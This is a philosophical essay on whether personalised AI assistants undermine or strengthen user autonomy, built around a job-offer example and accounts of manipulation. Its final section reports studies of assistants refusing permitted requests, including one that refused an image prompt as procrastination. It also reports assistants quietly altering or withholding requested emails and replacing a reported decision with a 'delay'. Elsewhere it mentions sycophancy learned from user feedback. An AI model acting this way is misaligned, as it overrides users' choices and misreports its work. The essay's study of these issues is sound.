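A decision can be influenced by others and still be fully a person's own. People change their minds because of teachers, novels and sisters, and rarely feel that they have lost any autonomy. To claim that an assistant has undermined someone's autonomy, one needs a view of what makes a choice that person's own and, usually, of which influences count as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about both, and people applying different theories can reach opposite conclusions about the same ordinary conversation.

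### One job offer, three conversations

Suppose a firm in Minneapolis offers the Denver user a job, and she asks her assistant whether to take it. The assistant has stored that her father lives there and has had two falls this year, and that she hates being in debt. The conversation could go like this:

- *Honest advice.* The assistant recommends the job. It points out that she would live twenty minutes from her father, that cheaper rent would let her clear her loan a year sooner, and that she would see much less of her friends. All of this is true, and the assistant picked these points because they concern what she cares about most.
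- *Paid advice.* The assistant gives the same answer, word for word. But a recruiter secretly pays the company behind the assistant for every user who accepts a job, and the company has instructed the assistant to recommend the recruiter's jobs using only true statements.
- *Delegated choice.* Nobody pays anybody. She has gone back and forth for a month, is sick of it, and tells the assistant to decide for her. It replies "Take the job" without giving reasons, and she does.

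The honest and paid advice are worded identically, so any difference between them must come from the payment, which affects what the assistant would have said in other circumstances. If her father had lived in Denver, the honest assistant might have advised her to stay, while the paid one would have looked for other true things to say about Minneapolis.

### What makes a choice one's own?

Harry Frankfurt's answer, from a 1971 article, concerns how people regard their own desires. A reluctant addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he disowns. A willing addict has the same craving but is happy to have it, so he endorses the desire he acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will. Later writers used his idea to explain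 autonomy. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view but added that the person's reflection must be free from manipulation by others. He later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires, and instead required that they be able to ask whether they do.

John Christman (1991) asks whether a person would have resisted the process that gave them a desire if they had paid attention to it at the time, with nothing clouding their judgment. An example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* shows why this history might matter. A woman who grew up believing that women should be subordinate to men reflects on her own submissiveness and approves of it. On Frankfurt's account, her approval seems to be enough to make it autonomous. Christman can ask whether she would have accepted the upbringing that taught her to approve, although a thorough enough upbringing might have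 taught her to accept the upbringing too.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes autonomous people as part-authors of their own lives. Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, summarises Raz's conditions for autonomy as rationality (understanding the grounds for one's choice), optionality (having an adequate range of worthwhile options) and independence (being free from coercion and manipulation). Raz illustrates the need for good options with a man trapped in a pit, who has enough food but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. His life is not autonomous, even if he endorses every decision he makes.

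Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn from others how to make choices and need others' cooperation to act on them. Some relational theorists claim only that relationships can help or hinder autonomy. Marina Oshana goes further and argues that someone under another's control isn't autonomous, however contented they feel. Paul Benson emphasises self-trust, using a variation on the plot of the film *Gaslight*, in which a woman comes to believe that she is losing her mind. She can still reflect on what she wants, but no longer considers herself fit to act on her conclusions.

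Applied to the job offer, these accounts give roughly the following verdicts.

| Account | Honest advice | Paid advice | Delegated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous, if she stands behind her desire to go | Autonomous, for the same reason | Autonomous, if she stands behind her desire to defer |
| Christman | Autonomous | Depends on whether she would have resisted the advice had she known about the payment | Autonomous, if she accepts how she came to defer |
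| Raz | Autonomous | Not fully autonomous, because the company manipulated her | Autonomous, as long as she understands why she deferred and can still refuse |
| Oshana and Benson | Autonomous, if she was in a position to ignore the advice | Doubtful, because the company has power over her that she can't check | Doubtful, if she deferred because she no longer trusts herself |

Frankfurt's account has the most trouble with the recruiter case, because the payment leaves her desires, and her opinion of them, exactly as honest advice would have. Dworkin's extra condition could identify the problem only with the help of a theory of manipulation, which would then provide the whole explanation.

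Christman's test gets closer, but she might react in more than one way to learning about the recruiter. She might say that she would never have listened, or she might be furious with the company and still glad that she wants to go, since her father's falls are real whoever mentioned them. It is unclear whether anger at the company counts as rejecting the process that formed her desire. Raz can object to the payment even if she is glad, because he holds that manipulation subjects one person's will to another's, which is an affront whether or not the result suits her.

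The dispute about delegation concerns a user's reasons for deferring to an assistant, which her request might not reveal. On Frankfurt's or Dworkin's account, someone who has weighed a decision for a month and reached a tie loses little by letting an assistant break it. Benson's account gives more weight to how that month affected her. If a long run of confident answers has convinced her that she can't be trusted with her own life, she has lost something that matters more than this one decision.

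### What counts as manipulation?

Defining manipulation as any influence between rational persuasion and coercion is too broad, because it would include dressing smartly for an interview. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of the narrower definitions by whether they emphasise bypassing reason, trickery or pressure.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses in making decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily find out. Their example is a psychiatrist's advert, which is harmless when shown to everyone who visits a health website but manipulative when shown only to people whom an advertiser suspects of being depressed, at the hours when they probably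 feel worst. They argue that open influence is different because people can take it into account.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is open. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The daughter can see what he is doing but cancels the trip anyway. Klenk also finds it odd that a car salesman's ploy should stop being manipulation once a customer sees through it, when the salesman has done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues would call the ploy a failed attempt at manipulation. That answer fits the salesman, whose customer escapes, but it fits the father less well because he gets what he wants. It also relies on people discounting influences they know about, which the investors in the fund experiment failed to do.

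*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards, as the influencer understands them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. This explains how a person can manipulate with true statements alone, for instance by dwelling on a trivial risk until it seems enormous. It explains nagging less well, because a teenager who wears a parent down over a new phone hasn't given the parent any false idea. Noggle's 2025 version therefore adds another kind of mistake, in which pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment.

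For Klenk, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. Someone manipulates if they want another person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk at first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators take great pains. The same article discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes. On Klenk's view, this politician manipulates the voters, even though an honest colleague might make the same speech.

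| Account | Honest advice | Paid advice | Delegated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulation, if she can easily see what the assistant is doing | Manipulation, if her worry about her father counts as a weakness | Not manipulation |
| Noggle | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the company wants her to think the assistant is neutral | Not manipulation |
| Klenk | Depends on why the assistant gives these reasons | Manipulation | Arguably manipulation, because the assistant shows her no reasons |

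The idea of a weakness is hard to apply because Susser and colleagues include people's particular fears, hopes and desires, as well as their finances. If all of these count, so does almost everything in a user model, and only concealment separates manipulation from ordinary personalisation. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what must be hidden, and suggests the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. Even in the honest conversation, the Denver user may not realise that the assistant mentioned her father because of something she typed months ago. If hiding how a message was produced is enough, much well-meant personalisation is close to manipulation.

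On Noggle's account, there is little wrong with the individual sentences of the paid answer. Her father and her debts really are what matters most to her, and she is right to care about them. But she mistakenly believes that the assistant is on her side. If the company encourages that belief, it has manipulated her by this standard. It is harder to judge a company that stays silent and hopes she won't question the belief.

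Klenk's account best explains what is wrong with the paid advice, since the company would have used any true statements that worked. But it also casts doubt on the honest advice. If developers trained the assistant purely to win a thumbs-up, it mentions her father because users approve of such remarks, and helping her understand her situation is at most a side effect. Real training also rewards other things, such as correctness, so the assistant may produce a given sentence partly because it is informative and partly because people like it. Klenk acknowledges the danger of defining manipulation so broadly that it covers too much generative AI.

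Delegation also shows how broad Klenk's definition is. If a user asks only for a verdict and the assistant replies "Take the job", it has shown her no reasons, so it may be manipulating her if the definition is taken literally. One could answer that a verdict from a reliable adviser is itself a reason. Klenk could also accept the label, because Klenk doesn't treat all manipulation as wrong and suspects that parents often manipulate small children without doing anything wrong.

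### Does manipulation always reduce autonomy?

According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if it leads to something they wanted. If someone secretly gets a friend to eat better, the friend is healthier but cannot explain their own behaviour. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who would rather choose his own furniture than have a decorator choose it better, and who cares more about choosing for himself where to work and how to live.

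Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, dispute the connection between manipulation and loss of autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people free themselves from social expectations. It reminds Cordula, a keen user, of her goals and invites her to question where they came from. She drops several old friends whose company seemed merely conventional, takes up triathlon training, and endorses the change on reflection. Klenk and Hancock think that Cordula passes the usual tests of autonomy but that the app has still manipulated her.

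This example relies on a feeling that something is wrong, and that feeling has other explanations. The app does what Cordula asked, so perhaps it has given her bad advice about friendship rather than manipulated her. A relational theorist might say that she has lost autonomy because fewer people are around to tell her she is making a mistake. The more general argument is stronger. However carefully someone endorses a choice, one can ask where the endorsement came from, and then where the grounds for it came from. A theory that required every step in this history to be free of manipulation would leave nobody autonomous, so any workable theory has to tolerate some manipulation in a person's past.

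Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, doubts that autonomy is the main issue. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets, and that people would not want to remove all manipulation from their lives, since courtship depends on some of it. Defenders of autonomy can reply that false information makes people less able to get what they have chosen to pursue. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong because it violates the terms of a relationship, which fits the recruiter's case well. The Denver user consulted an assistant that presented itself as her adviser while working for someone else. That would be a betrayal even if Minneapolis was the right choice and her decision was autonomous under every theory.

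### Are personalised assistants a special threat?

Danaher thinks critics often overstate the threat. Danaher considered each of Raz's conditions at a time when the familiar assistants were Siri, Cortana and Google Assistant. A person who follows a recommendation without understanding it may fall short of the rationality condition, but usually knows why they chose to defer. Filtering can improve someone's options, since nobody can consider every film, flat or vacancy. Danaher takes the risk of manipulation more seriously, but points out that nobody's beliefs and preferences are entirely of their own making. The Denver user, for example, may well have got her dislike of debt from her father.

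This rules out any theory that defines autonomy as freedom from outside influence. Some outside influences may still be worse than others, and there are several reasons to worry about personalised assistants in particular.

An assistant can use stored information about a user to choose its arguments, while the user knows next to nothing about the assistant's instructions. A friend who wants a woman to move to Minneapolis will also choose the arguments likely to sway her, and probably knows more about her than an assistant's memory contains. But she knows things about the friend too, such as that he has a spare room there to let. Doctors and lawyers also know much more about their clients than their clients know about them, and people accept this largely because those professionals owe them loyalty. So one-sided knowledge seems dangerous mainly when the better-informed party serves someone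 else. It may also be less powerful than critics assume, since profiles did little to make political arguments more persuasive, though they mattered more in the stock rankings.

Assistants can also influence every stage of a decision. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term *hypernudging* for technology that keeps rearranging the options a person sees as it learns how they respond. An assistant might suggest looking outside Denver, draw up the shortlist, estimate living costs, summarise the offer and draft the letter of acceptance. Suppose that at each of these five stages she has an 80% chance of continuing towards the move, and that slight bias in the assistant's help raises this to 90%. Her chance of ending up in Minneapolis rises from about 33% to 59%, although the assistant added only 10 points at each stage. Claude Code seems to have influenced the analysts' final recommendations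 in much the same way, through earlier technical choices. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that influence built into defaults, suggestions and conversation is harder to spot and easier to tolerate than a visible trick.

Danaher replies that hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging only in degree, and that it tends to give people what they have already shown they like. But differences of degree can matter a lot. A colleague who comments on every decision someone makes has much more control over that person's life than one who comments on a single decision.

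An assistant's influence is most troubling when the assistant shapes what a person wants and then satisfies that want. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an assistant soothes Alice until she no longer minds eating badly. In Danaher's article, the complexity scientist David Krakauer makes the same point with Homer's lotus eaters, who tasted the fruit and stopped wanting to go home. Danaher advises people to trust their own sense of whether a choice has made them happy, because nobody else is better placed to judge. That is sound advice about a restaurant recommendation, but it would not protect Alice or the lotus eaters, because they were happy with the result.

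But a child who comes to love piano lessons is also glad to have a desire that someone else instilled. The influence seems to undermine autonomy when the person can no longer reconsider the change and reject it. Odysseus's men could not do this after eating the lotus, and he had to drag them weeping back to the ship.

Handing over small decisions might also become so habitual that people no longer choose to do it. Danaher responds to this objection with what he calls the paradox of internal automaticity. People do many things on autopilot without any technology, such as saying "I love you" back to a partner, and few see their own habits as an assault on their autonomy. He concedes that this weakens the objection without refuting it. The comparison is also imperfect because a person's own habits usually change slowly and through experience, whereas a company can change its assistant's recommendations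 overnight while the user keeps following them out of habit.

### Many users, few advisers

Even if each conversation is harmless, it may be a problem that so many people get their advice from the same few companies. One person's friend may be biased in favour of Minneapolis and another's biased against it, so across a country these biases partly cancel out. A widely used assistant's biases don't cancel out, because they tilt the advice in the same direction for all its users.

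Such a bias could affect many people without anyone noticing. If an assistant with 200 million users raised the share choosing some option by half a percentage point, it would change a million decisions. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size on an evenly split choice. Together, the two groups would be roughly four times the size of the largest persuasion experiment described earlier. Individual users would also have little to complain about, since 199 out of 200 would have chosen the same thing anyway.

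Danaher takes the concentration of control seriously, but gives three reasons for keeping it in perspective:

- Religions and states have always had an outsized influence on people's choices, and for centuries the Church had more power over ordinary Europeans than any technology company has today.
- When only a few well-known companies are in charge, it is easier to find out who was responsible and hold them to account, as happened to Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over voters' data.
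- People can choose smaller, specialised assistants.

The comparison with the Church shows that concentrated influence is not new, but few people would say that medieval Europeans had much personal autonomy. Accountability helps only after someone notices the problem, and a half-point tilt is very hard to notice. The availability of smaller assistants is a better reply, provided they don't all rely on the same underlying models.

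Danaher also suggests that individuals consider how many options they have and who built the assistant. It is best to do without one when there are only a few options and the company's motives are abhorrent, but there is much to gain when there are far too many options and the motives are acceptable. By this rule, the Denver user would have more reason to consult an assistant about 400 vacancies than about one offer. But she would also need to know the company's motives, which are hidden from her because the recruiter's payment is secret.

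Another objection is that power can limit freedom even when nobody uses it. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. On this view, a provider that could quietly redirect the decisions of 200 million people already limits their freedom, even if its advice has been faultless so far. Danaher would probably answer that users can leave, but the strength of that answer depends on how easily they can take their history and habits with them.

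### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

In the paid conversation, people at the company meant to influence her, but often nobody intends the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase a target such as sales or time spent on the site. The algorithm may well settle on tactics that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen them. An assistant that learns from thumbs-up ratings to flatter insecure people is a similar case.

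One view is that manipulation requires intent, so influence that nobody intended is not manipulation. Another is that influence should be judged by its effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Some philosophers compromise and say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that they exert "manipulation-like" influence. Klenk replaces intention with function. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping people subscribed, which explains its design even if no employee wanted to trap anyone. On this account, a video recommender that selects whatever holds people's attention can count as manipulative, because showing viewers good reasons to watch does not help explain what it selects.

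The designers may also be at fault. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by aiming for a result and not caring how they get it. This seems to describe a company that trains an assistant on approval alone and doesn't check what the assistant has learned. The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the result has been weak since at least 2025, when OpenAI published its own account of how user feedback had contributed to sycophancy.

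In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney avoids the question of intent by defining manipulation by its effect on the person. AI-generated content is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with the relevant information and time to think. Tarsney intends this as a stricter standard than people normally apply to one another. It is easier to apply to a machine than a test of motives is, but the result in the recruiter case is surprising. Under this definition, the assistant didn't manipulate the Denver user if she would still choose Minneapolis after hearing about the payment and thinking it over.

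Whether anyone intended the influence matters more on some theories of autonomy than on others. Christman's test concerns the user's history and doesn't require that anyone meant her harm. Intention matters more for Raz, because being subject to another person's will is different from being unlucky in one's surroundings. If an assistant came to flatter a user without anyone intending it, Raz's objection about independence is weaker, though the user may be just as badly placed to think clearly about her job.

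### Is feeling free evidence of being free?

Whether a person feels pressured by an assistant is weak evidence of whether it undermines their autonomy. Someone who feels nagged or cornered has usually noticed something real, but the absence of that feeling is less informative because the influences people worry about most don't produce it. Evgeny Morozov, whom Danaher quotes, compares the effect of predictive technology to invisible barbed wire, which people never see because they believe they can go anywhere.

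Suppose that 95% of people who decided freely feel that they did, and that 90% of people whom an assistant steered also feel that they decided freely. If the Denver user was equally likely to be in either group, feeling free would raise the probability that she decided freely from 50% to about 51%, and not feeling free would lower it to 33%. The real figures are unknown, but more than half of the analysts in the Claude Code experiment still felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's.

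This is a problem for Klenk and Hancock, who want researchers to study which experiences make people feel their autonomy is compromised. Such studies would help identify irritating technology, but they would miss the woman who approves of her own subordination. They might also count it as a loss of autonomy when an assistant bluntly told someone an unwelcome truth.

A more revealing question is whether she would stand by the decision if she knew how it came about. That means telling her what the assistant had stored about her, what its instructions were and who was paying, and then asking again whether she wants to go. Asking before she moves would reveal more about how she decided, because people tend to make peace with what they have already done. After a year in Minneapolis, with her father nearby and a lease in her name, she would probably say yes whatever she learned about the recruiter.

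## Can a personalised assistant make its user more autonomous?

The theories that explain how an assistant can undermine autonomy also imply that it can increase autonomy. If autonomy requires understanding one's options, an assistant that finds and explains them increases it. If autonomy requires acting on one's values rather than on impulse, an assistant that remembers those values might also help. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* makes a similar point about health recommendations that bring people closer to their true interests.

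People who argue that a personalised assistant can make its user more autonomous have compared it to a part of the user's own mind, a corrector of biases, a Socratic questioner, and a spokesperson for someone who can no longer speak. Most of the findings from two 2026 studies count against this idea, although neither study involved an assistant with long-term memory.

### A tool that is part of one's own mind

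In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

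Extended to assistants and autonomy, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether information is part of someone's mind depends on what it does for them, not on whether it is inside their head.
2. An assistant's memory can do for its user what the notebook does for Otto.
3. People don't lose autonomy by using their own minds to decide.
4. So a person who relies on such an assistant is still thinking for themselves, and can do so with a better memory.

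Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's notebook a convincing case, though they think the fourth may not be essential. An assistant's memory has some of these features.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Does an assistant's memory have it? |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it | Only for very heavy users |
| He can get at the information easily | Usually, as long as the service is running |
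| He accepts what he finds there automatically | Often, though users sometimes argue with advice |
| He once consciously accepted each entry, which is why it is there | Yes for notes the user wrote, but not for traits that software inferred |

By this standard, the Denver user's salary is a good candidate for part of her extended mind, but a note that she "worries about money" is a poor candidate if she has never seen it.

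Clark still holds the general view. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, he expects people to get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI. Some evidence suggests that people can gain from thinking alongside a machine. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that their decisions became better and more original after AI surpassed the best humans. However, this is a benefit of AI in general, not personalised AI specifically, and the players were learning from the machine rather than consulting it during a game.

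An obvious objection is that a notebook has no provider with interests of its own. Otto wrote every entry himself, and nobody makes money from where he goes. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in, and leave the question open. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment on a similar question, in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When University of Waterloo researchers added a word to the list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. A notebook resembles memory because its user trusts it automatically, and that trust is easy to exploit.

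Even if an assistant were part of its user's mind, that wouldn't guarantee the user's autonomy. A reluctant addict's craving is part of his mind, and it still stops him from governing his life. The idea that assistants are part of the mind is a better reason to protect users from the companies that provide them. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that quietly edits an assistant's memory is doing something much worse than changing a product.

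Unlike notebooks, assistants also suggest thoughts the user hasn't had yet. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) places this between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's mind with a tool, because the AI contributes while the person is still working out what they want to say. The risks it discusses include a loss of authenticity and the atrophy of people's own creativity.

### Does personalised help feel like one's own?

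*AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt an essay was less their own when they wrote it with personalised AI suggestions. We would expect the opposite if personalisation made an assistant more like a part of its user's mind. In the study, 46 people read two opposing newspaper articles on a topic such as vaping, highlighted whatever they liked, and then wrote an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The suggestions drew only on the highlighted passages for 24 participants and on the full articles for the other 22. Participants knew which kind of suggestion they were getting.

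| Average result | Suggestions from the writer's own highlights | Suggestions from the full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Share of the AI's suggested passages accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Share of the final essay that was unedited AI text | 92% | 71% |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The personalised group spent longer reading, about nine and a half minutes compared with six and a half. But Qin and colleagues think that people had come to use highlighting for "feeding the AI" rather than for understanding the articles. Within that group, people who highlighted more felt less ownership of their essays.

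The lower ratings may be accurate. Someone whose essay is 92% unedited AI text has written less of it than someone whose essay is 71% AI text, and has good reason to feel less like its author. The personalised group may have accepted so much more AI text because they felt that the suggestions already reflected their own choices, or because they wanted the effort they had put into highlighting to be worthwhile. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

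It also tested an unusual kind of personalisation, in which GPT-4.1 was told which passages a person had marked, but nothing about their values, history or way of writing. Qin and colleagues cite research on a different system, GhostWriter, which learns an author's style and lets them adjust it. Its personalisation gave writers a stronger sense of ownership and more satisfaction with the AI's suggestions. Perhaps people feel more ownership when they direct how the assistant writes than when they only supply its material, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

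### Help against one's own biases

A more practical argument is that people often fail to get what they themselves want. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *choice engine* for a tool that recommends choices to a person based on information about them. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) argues that such engines could make up for missing information and correct biases while leaving people free to ignore the recommendations.

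This argument depends on personalisation, because help that treats everyone alike often affects the wrong people. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than those without it, and that the average person in one large sample would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An engine with information about each user could limit its help to the people who need it.

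Sunstein's main example of a bias is *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose an efficient fridge costs $300 more than an ordinary one and saves $50 a year for ten years, or $500 in all. A buyer who treats each future dollar as worth 50 cents today values that saving at $250, so they choose the ordinary fridge and end up $200 worse off. An engine that pointed this out would help them make the choice they would probably later wish they had made.

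But another buyer might choose the ordinary fridge because they are moving abroad in four years and the other model would save them only $200 by then. Only the first buyer is making a mistake, although both choose the same fridge. Someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and an engine that gets this wrong will pressure people to give up good reasons.

In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord argues that this problem gets worse over time. Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases. McCord replies that the engine ends up defining this ideal chooser. Each recommendation shapes what the user wants next, until "The Engine recommends what she wants and she wants what the Engine recommends." McCord distinguishes *agency*, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which includes setting the standards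 by which one judges the options. An engine could increase a user's agency while eroding their autonomy.

How serious this is depends on how strongly the engine steers the user. Sunstein's mildest version only offers a menu. A stronger one adds obstacles, such as asking "are you sure?" or requiring extra clicks, and the strongest forbids some choices. A menu that showed each fridge's total cost over four years and over ten would help both buyers without anyone having to decide which of them was biased. A user can also define the bias herself, for example by telling her assistant that she always underestimates running costs. Neither approach fully answers McCord's objection, since somebody still chooses what the menu includes, but both leave much more of the judgment to the user.

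McCord's other claim, borrowed from John Stuart Mill, is that judgment weakens when people don't use it. This seems right about judgment in general but less convincing about choices such as which fridge to buy. Someone who lets an engine choose their household appliances may have more energy left for deciding where to live. McCord cites work by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. This harm concerns learning mathematics, however, and a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided it.

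Sunstein accepts that a company could build an engine to serve its own interests, for instance by enrolling workers in retirement plans with high fees. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he still defends the idea but says it needs legal safeguards against manipulation. The case is therefore strongest for an engine with honest instructions, but users can't check for themselves whether the instructions are honest.

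### Questions instead of answers

An assistant that only asked questions would not have to decide which of its user's preferences were biases. The philosopher Philipp Koralus argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) that even well-meant nudges threaten autonomy when AI delivers them on a huge scale. He wants developers to model AI on Socratic dialogue, so that it supports open-ended inquiry and people keep control of their own judgments. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a similar assistant for moral decisions. It would check facts, ask what the user meant by a word like "fair", and point out contradictions, but leave the verdict to the user.

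The reasoning is that a judgment is more fully someone's own if they have tested it against objections and would give it up for a good reason. Questions get people to do that testing themselves. If the Denver user says she can't take the job in Minneapolis because it would be "running away", a Socratic assistant might ask whether she would say the same of a friend who moved to be near a sick parent. She may still stay in Denver, but she will understand her reasons better.

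Questions can also steer people toward an answer, as Socrates's do in Plato's *Meno*. He claims to teach an enslaved boy nothing about geometry and only to ask him questions, but many of the questions nearly state the answer, and the boy mostly agrees. Even small changes in wording can affect people's answers. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students estimated about 40 miles an hour when asked about cars that "smashed" into each other, and about 32 when asked about cars that "contacted" each other.

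A user model makes leading questions easier to write. An assistant that remembers the Denver user's father could ask how she would feel if he fell again while she was still in Denver. If it remembers that she was lonely in her first year in Denver, it could ask whom she would ring in Minneapolis on a bad evening. Both questions are fair, but asking only one could determine her decision. She might also trust the result more than a recommendation because she would feel she had worked it out herself, which could be very useful to a provider with something to sell.

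Evidence on whether questioning helps comes mostly from education, where the assistants were not necessarily personalised. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* reviews studies in which AI produced small-to-medium improvements in higher-order thinking by giving several rounds of feedback, offering other perspectives and comparing options. It also describes a randomised experiment in which students supported by ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students supported by a human expert, but monitored and regulated their own work less. GPT-4 has also reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, though more by presenting evidence than by asking questions. These results make it plausible that a well-designed assistant can improve someone's reasoning, but they don't show whether knowing the user would make its questions more helpful or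 more leading.

Such an assistant may also struggle to find users, since people were lukewarm when Cheng and colleagues showed them replies that gave fewer verdicts.

### Speaking for someone who can't

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, someone else has to choose their treatment. The usual ethical standard is to choose as the patient would have chosen, but relatives often don't know what that would be. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between treatment and no treatment.

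Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) propose a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model that developers would train further on one person's own material, such as earlier treatment decisions. An older proposal would have predicted a patient's wishes from those of people with similar demographic characteristics. Critics objected that this ignored the patient's own reasons, and Earp and colleagues designed their version partly to answer them. Their case has three premises:

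1. Respecting a person's autonomy includes following their values after they can no longer express them.
2. Relatives often misjudge those values and find the responsibility agonising.
3. A model trained on what the person said and did could predict their wishes more accurately, and for reasons closer to their own.

Earp and colleagues argued that such a predictor was feasible but did not build one, so the claim about its accuracy is untested. Ordinary chat histories have given models only limited information about people's temperaments, and values may be no easier to infer.

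Predicting what a user would choose, even perfectly, is not the same as letting her choose. Suppose an assistant could predict the Denver user's response to any job offer with 95% accuracy. If it accepted the Minneapolis job for her, she would probably get the outcome she would have chosen, but the assistant would have made the decision. There may not even have been a fact to predict, because someone who is truly torn settles what she wants partly by deciding.

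This objection is much weaker for an unconscious patient, who can't make a choice for the predictor to pre-empt. The realistic alternative is a relative's guess, and it's hard to see why a less accurate guess would respect the patient more. The argument for the predictor therefore seems the strongest of the four, but it depends on the person being unable to decide, so it gives little support to an assistant that decides for someone who could be asked.

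A predictor also learns from a person's past statements, and their values may have changed since. People who become seriously ill sometimes come to value a life that they once said they would find unbearable. A model trained on what they wrote in good health would reflect their earlier values.

### Loyalty to a past self

The same problem arises for healthy users who change their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term *relational schema lock-in* for cases in which an assistant, without permission, lets its accumulated picture of a user override what the user now asks for. This is the opposite of sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what a user says now. In one user report, someone asked for one more image prompt and called it their last attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the request as procrastination and refused.

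Yang tested six models with a simulated executive who had removed an employee, Alex. Over ten rounds, the executive and the model discussed whether the removal was right. The executive then asked the model to write an email or announcement that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times.

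Even when the models wrote the message, they didn't always follow the instruction. Of the 197 messages they produced, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or a more conciliatory tone. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies contained an email that reported this decision. Another 45 contained no usable email, and the emails in the remaining 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

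Some of this resistance seems reasonable. In 38 of the 41 runs in which Claude did not write the message about Alex, it asked the executive, who had given no reason for the reversal, to explain or reconsider. A human adviser who had just spent an hour hearing the opposite would probably also ask what had changed. Altering the email without telling the user is much harder to defend, because the user can't respond to an objection they don't know about.

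Yang then studied how such behaviour affects people. In an imaginary scenario, 360 US adults invested $10,000 in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After the main investor pulled out most of its money, they chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies all followed a script, which differed between groups.

| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled the investment |
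|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Questioned the decision without citing their reasons | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Asked whether they wanted to hear its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
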